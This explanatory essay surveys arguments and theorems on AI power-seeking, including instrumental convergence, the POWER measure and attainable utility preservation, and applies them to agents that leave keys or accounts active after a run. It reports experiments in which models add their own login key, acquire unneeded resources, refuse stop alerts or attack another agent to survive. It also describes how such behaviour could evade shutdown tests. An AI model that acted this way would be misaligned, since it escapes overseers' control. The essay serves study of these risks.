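The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in two papers in 2008. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes his claim that all advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, a philosopher, accepted the underlying idea but thought "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people pursue many different goals by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

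Bostrom's own version begins with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Even so, he argues, many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these would improve their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check and recheck its count, as long as doing so had no downside and it had no better use for them.

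Bostrom adds that agents may not find resources worth acquiring if they can't get them easily, so an agent has more reason to open an account when sign-up takes a single command than when it takes a long form. His argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends into the future. The society's task extends past the run because the booking site has to stay up until the conference ends on 24 June. An agent whose goal was to keep the site up would have a reason to leave the hosting account open for three weeks, but not for a year.

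### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, while one with γ near 1 values the distant future almost as much as the present.

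In this model, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in the agent's current state *s*, and *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. E is the average over many possible goals. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't affect its reward. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

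The main result that holds for any discount rate compares two actions, where the futures available after one include a copy of those available after the other, with different states in the same arrangement. The action with more futures tends to give more POWER and to be the best choice. The proof also requires that the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the action with fewer futures, and can't reach either group of states by a third action.

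Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. These agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar groups of final situations. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single final situation that they can never leave.

"Tend to" here means that if the rewards of any goal are reassigned among the states in every possible way, the larger option is best in at least as many cases as the smaller one. This counts possible goals regardless of how likely developers are to give them to an agent, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. Their proofs also cover only agents that act optimally and can see the full state of their environment, and real agents rarely do either. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

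### An account that opens three outcomes

As a small example of the theorem, suppose an agent can open an account and then choose one of three outcomes, such as publishing a site, sending messages or storing files. If it declines, only one outcome remains, such as working on the local machine. Nobody knows how the agent values the four outcomes, so the example uses values that are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

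Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them require the account, so the probability that the best outcome requires the account is 3/4.

The average value of the best available outcome also rises, from 1/2 with one outcome to 3/4 with three, because the best of *n* such values averages *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that settles on an outcome worth *x* collects γ*x* + γ²*x* + … = γ*x*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in the definition gives *x* again. POWER therefore equals the average best value, which is 3/4 after opening the account and 1/2 after declining it, at any discount rate above 0.

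The example also shows what "most goals" means. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest value goes to an outcome reached through the account, and in the other 6 it goes to the outcome reached without it.

If the run ends immediately after the choice, the agent reaches none of the four outcomes, so their values make no difference to it and the account no longer has an advantage. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case in their model. When γ is 0 and every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the option with more futures is no more likely to be best than the other.

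The same reasoning applies to an account that the agent opened earlier and has finished using. If the agent values only what happens during its own run, closing the account at its last step or leaving it open affects nothing it values, so it has no reason to keep the account. It usually has no reason to close it either, and closing takes steps that it could spend on the task. The account therefore stays open unless somebody has made closing it part of the task.

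The theorem can explain why an agent would want an account that it can still use, but it can explain a leftover account only if we also assume that the agent's goal extends past the end of its run. Such a goal can be harmless. For example, an agent that wanted the conference to go well would have a goal that extended three weeks past the end of its run.

### Objections from cost and incomparable options

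Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim that resources would be useful from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but the wealth isn't worth the time, so Gallow is unlikely to pursue it. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since this would delay the delivery.

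Even a moderate disadvantage to opening the account changes the example a great deal. If opening it lowers the value of the agent's outcome by *c*, on the same scale from 0 to 1, the chance that opening it is still worthwhile is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

| Cost of opening the account | Chance that opening it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

A cost equal to a quarter of the scale eliminates the tendency. Gallow warns against assuming that costs fall as agents become more capable, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and the argument was supposed to work without knowing what the agent wants. That is a fair criticism of the general argument, but a language model working on a task usually has a limited number of steps, so a sign-up that takes one step leaves more steps for the task than one that takes fifty.

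Gallow also works out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In a one-off choice between two actions with different consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to pick options that leave it more choices later, which agrees with the account example. Gallow distinguishes this from a bias towards resources or power. More options take longer to consider, for instance, and can provoke resentment in others who have fewer. Gallow finds two other biases, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping present desires, and concludes that all three give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

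*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. If one situation offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is never worse off in the first situation and is sometimes better off. A free account can put the agent in such a situation if the agent can open it and then ignore it. In the example, opening the account would then leave four outcomes available instead of three, and the best of them would have an average value of 4/5.

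Tarsney gives money, energy and computing power as examples of resources that might help with any goal. An agent would accept some risk to get such a resource. In the original account example, an agent that didn't yet know how it would value the outcomes would accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending with nothing, because two-thirds of 3/4 is 1/2.

Tarsney admits that real choices seldom allow such clear comparisons, since most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that any measure of power that works for unknown goals must leave some pairs of options unranked. The theory predicts behaviour better for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A forgotten maps key gives an agent far less power than that, so the theory is little help in predicting whether an agent will keep one.

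Two other philosophers are more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Thorstad argued in 2024 that the formal theorems don't show what they are claimed to show and don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts can support its frightening conclusions.

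Tarsney agrees that the theorems rest on specific assumptions about agents' goals and environments, which is a good reason not to predict catastrophe directly from them. But the account example requires only that an account is worth having while the agent can use it, and Gallow's results are consistent with this.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Nobody has built an agent that always acts optimally, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the results to agents that choose partly at random or learn from experience. They found that the tendency to seek power also appears in non-optimal agents if changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, a property they call retargetability. If opening an account makes more outcomes reachable, more of the possible goals will lead such an agent to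 open it.

However, developers train agents towards the behaviour they want rather than choosing goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how much this helps. They cite CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

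Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either shut down or continue to any of *n* states that it can revisit indefinitely. They prove that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training would lead it to avoid shutdown.

1. Take a goal for which shutdown is the best choice. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for any of the *n* other states, because the agent could collect each of those repeatedly.
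2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. The agent now does better by continuing.
3. This new goal still fits the training, because neither state appeared in it.
4. The swap works with each of the *n* states, so every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that avoid it.

With three such states, at least 75% of the goals avoid shutdown, and with nine, at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that it gives enough weight to the future, and that the new situation is completely cut off from the states in its training. They also assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, because training might favour simple goals or goals close to what the developers intended.

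If developers score each run only on what it achieved before it ended, nothing that happens afterwards, including any use of leftover accounts, affects the score. Such training can't rule out a goal that values later events, so developers can't safely assume that an agent values only its own run just because it was trained on separate runs. But this doesn't show that most trained agents do value later runs, which would follow only if training picked goals at random.

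Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the more hopeful possibility that developers can train AI systems not to seek power. Evolution often rewarded people for seeking power, and no one was trying to prevent it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but still expects power-seeking by default from systems that plan strategically towards objectives their developers didn't intend. Developers could test whether training prevents leftover accounts by scoring agents on whether they close the accounts they open, then checking whether they also do so on services that weren't part of the training.

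### Experiments with language models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", observes that researchers commonly use evading human control as a stand-in for power-seeking. For example, they test whether a model interferes with an order to shut itself down or cheats to beat a stronger opponent at chess. These tests don't measure whether the model acquires resources.

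*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured acquisition more directly. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. In each run, the model did ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and could see the names of the tasks to come. Each model completed ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In one condition, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In another, they warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The third condition included both the threat and the warning, and the fourth included neither.

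Azarm and colleagues counted an action as power-seeking only if it went beyond the minimum that the task required. In one of their examples, which closely resembles a leftover credential, a model that has to secure remote logins also adds its own key to the administrator's list so that it can get back in later. They use this example to illustrate what their judge looked for and don't report how often it happened.

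An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40, or 1.4% of the total. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attribute much of it to confusion, because the model often started the next task without being asked. Acquiring unneeded resources was rarer than power-seeking as a whole, averaging 0.87% before correction. GPT-5 mini scored highest for this behaviour, at 3.7%.

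The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks (1%) when the threat was the only change, compared with 14 of 700 (2%) in the baseline condition, so the difference may be due to chance.

These low rates are reassuring about short tasks but may not hold for longer ones. Models showed power-seeking in 8.7% of cases when they needed 16 to 20 turns for a task, compared with 1.0% when they needed five or fewer. The judge missed nothing in 40 runs where the instructions openly told a model to seek power, but this tests only whether it can catch blatant cases. Azarm and colleagues had tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which more capable models have since replaced.

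How power-seeking a model appears also depends heavily on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.8% for acquiring resources, but it rejected 60 to 70% of the security alerts that told it to abandon a task, usually because it took them for attempts at manipulation. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately. If a study had used refusal to stop to measure power-seeking, the same model would have looked far more alarming.

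The benchmark compares what an agent acquired with what the task needed, so it would presumably count a key as harmless if the agent needed it but left it active afterward. The results therefore provide evidence about whether agents acquire too much, but almost none about whether they clean up.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a much higher rate, but in an artificial setting. The study placed two agents in a simulated world where energy was running out, and each could share its energy or attack the other to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either prompt. The percentages look more precise than they are, because the published averages and spreads fit only six trials for each model and prompt, which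 would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the first prompt and one of six under the second.

It is also doubtful that these attacks were power-seeking. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, classes an action as power-seeking when it aims at control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival requires. Attacking to avoid starvation counts as self-preservation. By that standard, GPT-4o's attacks show how it behaved when it lacked something it needed, which is a different situation from an agent having a leftover key it no longer needs.

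### Three explanations for a leftover key

An agent may have acquired a key because the task required it, and then neglected to delete it when the task ended. These two explanations often apply together, as they did with the society's maps key. Or the agent may have kept the key so that a later run could use it. This explanation comes closest to power-seeking, but only if keeping the key goes beyond what the task calls for. The agent that saved the passwords in the project folder, for example, did so on the society's behalf.

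Researchers can't tell which explanation is right just from finding a key that still works after a run. They could distinguish between the explanations by giving many copies of an agent the same job and changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Acquisition for the task | The agent creates no key when the job can be done without one |
| Neglect | The agent deletes the key when deletion takes one command or the instructions ask for it, and news of a later run makes no difference |
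| Provision for later runs | The agent spends effort that can't help its own run, such as extending the key's life or hiding a copy, and does so more when it expects a later run |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent copies its key to shared storage in 30 of 100 runs when it is told that another run will follow. If it does this in only 2 of 100 runs when it is told that no run will follow, it is likely saving the key for the later run. If it copies the key in 30 of 100 runs either way, it may simply have learned a habit of saving backups. The test should run one agent at a time, so that the copy can't be meant for another agent that is already running.

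The agent's written reasoning can help show why it left the key in place, but an agent may leave out its real reasons. A stronger test would be to delete the key after the task and give the agent something unrelated to do. An agent that had left the key through neglect would have no reason to react, so neglect would be hard to accept as the explanation if the agent created a replacement that the new task didn't need.

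Lasting resources can make shutdown less effective under all three explanations. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a state from which the agent can do nothing more. But a later run can still use a real agent's keys, accounts and money, as happened with the leftover signing key in July, whether the agent left them deliberately or through carelessness.

The reason an agent left a key behind affects how widely to search. A key that the agent neglected to delete is probably where the agent last used it. An agent that kept a key for later runs may have copied it elsewhere or created a second one, so deleting the key that was found may not be enough.

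Tests that check only whether an agent accepts shutdown would also miss provision. Bostrom points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of one process might matter less to an agent than the continuation of its goals. Such an agent might stop as soon as it was told to, having already left the resources a successor would need.

### A penalty for gaining ability

Alexander Turner and other researchers have also proposed a way to discourage agents from gaining power, called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue goals other than its task. Versions differ in how they scale the penalty, but a simple one is:

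*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / *N*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *R*′ is the reward after the penalty. The designer chooses *N* other goals, called auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing at that step. Σ adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars make every change count as positive, so the penalty applies when the agent loses ability as well as when it gains it.

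The following example is derived from this formula, not from an experiment. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to look up as many places on a map as possible. The agent can make one lookup per step with a key and none without one. It has only one chance to create the key, so if it does nothing at that step, there will never be a key. If it creates the key with *h* usable steps left in the run, it can make *h* lookups within the run instead of none, so the penalty is λ*h*. If the key works for *H* more steps after the run ends, a penalty that also counted those steps would be λ(*h* + *H*).

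| When the agent creates the key | Penalty within the run | Penalty if the next 1,000 steps count too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 usable steps left | 10λ | 1,010λ |
| 1 usable step left | λ | 1,001λ |
| No usable steps left | 0 | 1,000λ |

A penalty measured only within the run thus falls to zero for a key created at the last moment, however long the key works afterwards. As in the account example, the run ends before the agent can use what it has gained. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to delete an older key at the end, because deleting it would not change what the agent can do in the time remaining.

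The agent can do nothing after the run ends, so to count the later steps, *Q*ᵢ would have to include what a later run, or anyone else with the key, could do.

Even then, the longer measure would discourage cleanup. Suppose the key already exists when the agent reaches its last step. Doing nothing leaves 1,000 possible lookups, and deleting the key leaves none. The formula compares each action with doing nothing, so it penalizes the agent by 1,000λ for deleting the key and not at all for leaving it.

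The designer could fix this by comparing the end of the run with a world in which the agent had never created the key. The penalty would then be 1,000λ for leaving the key and zero for deleting it. But the society needs its maps key until 24 June, and an agent facing this penalty might delete it on the day the run ended. To avoid that, the penalty would have to count only lookups after the conference. Somebody would have to supply the date, and anybody who knows it could set the key to expire then instead.
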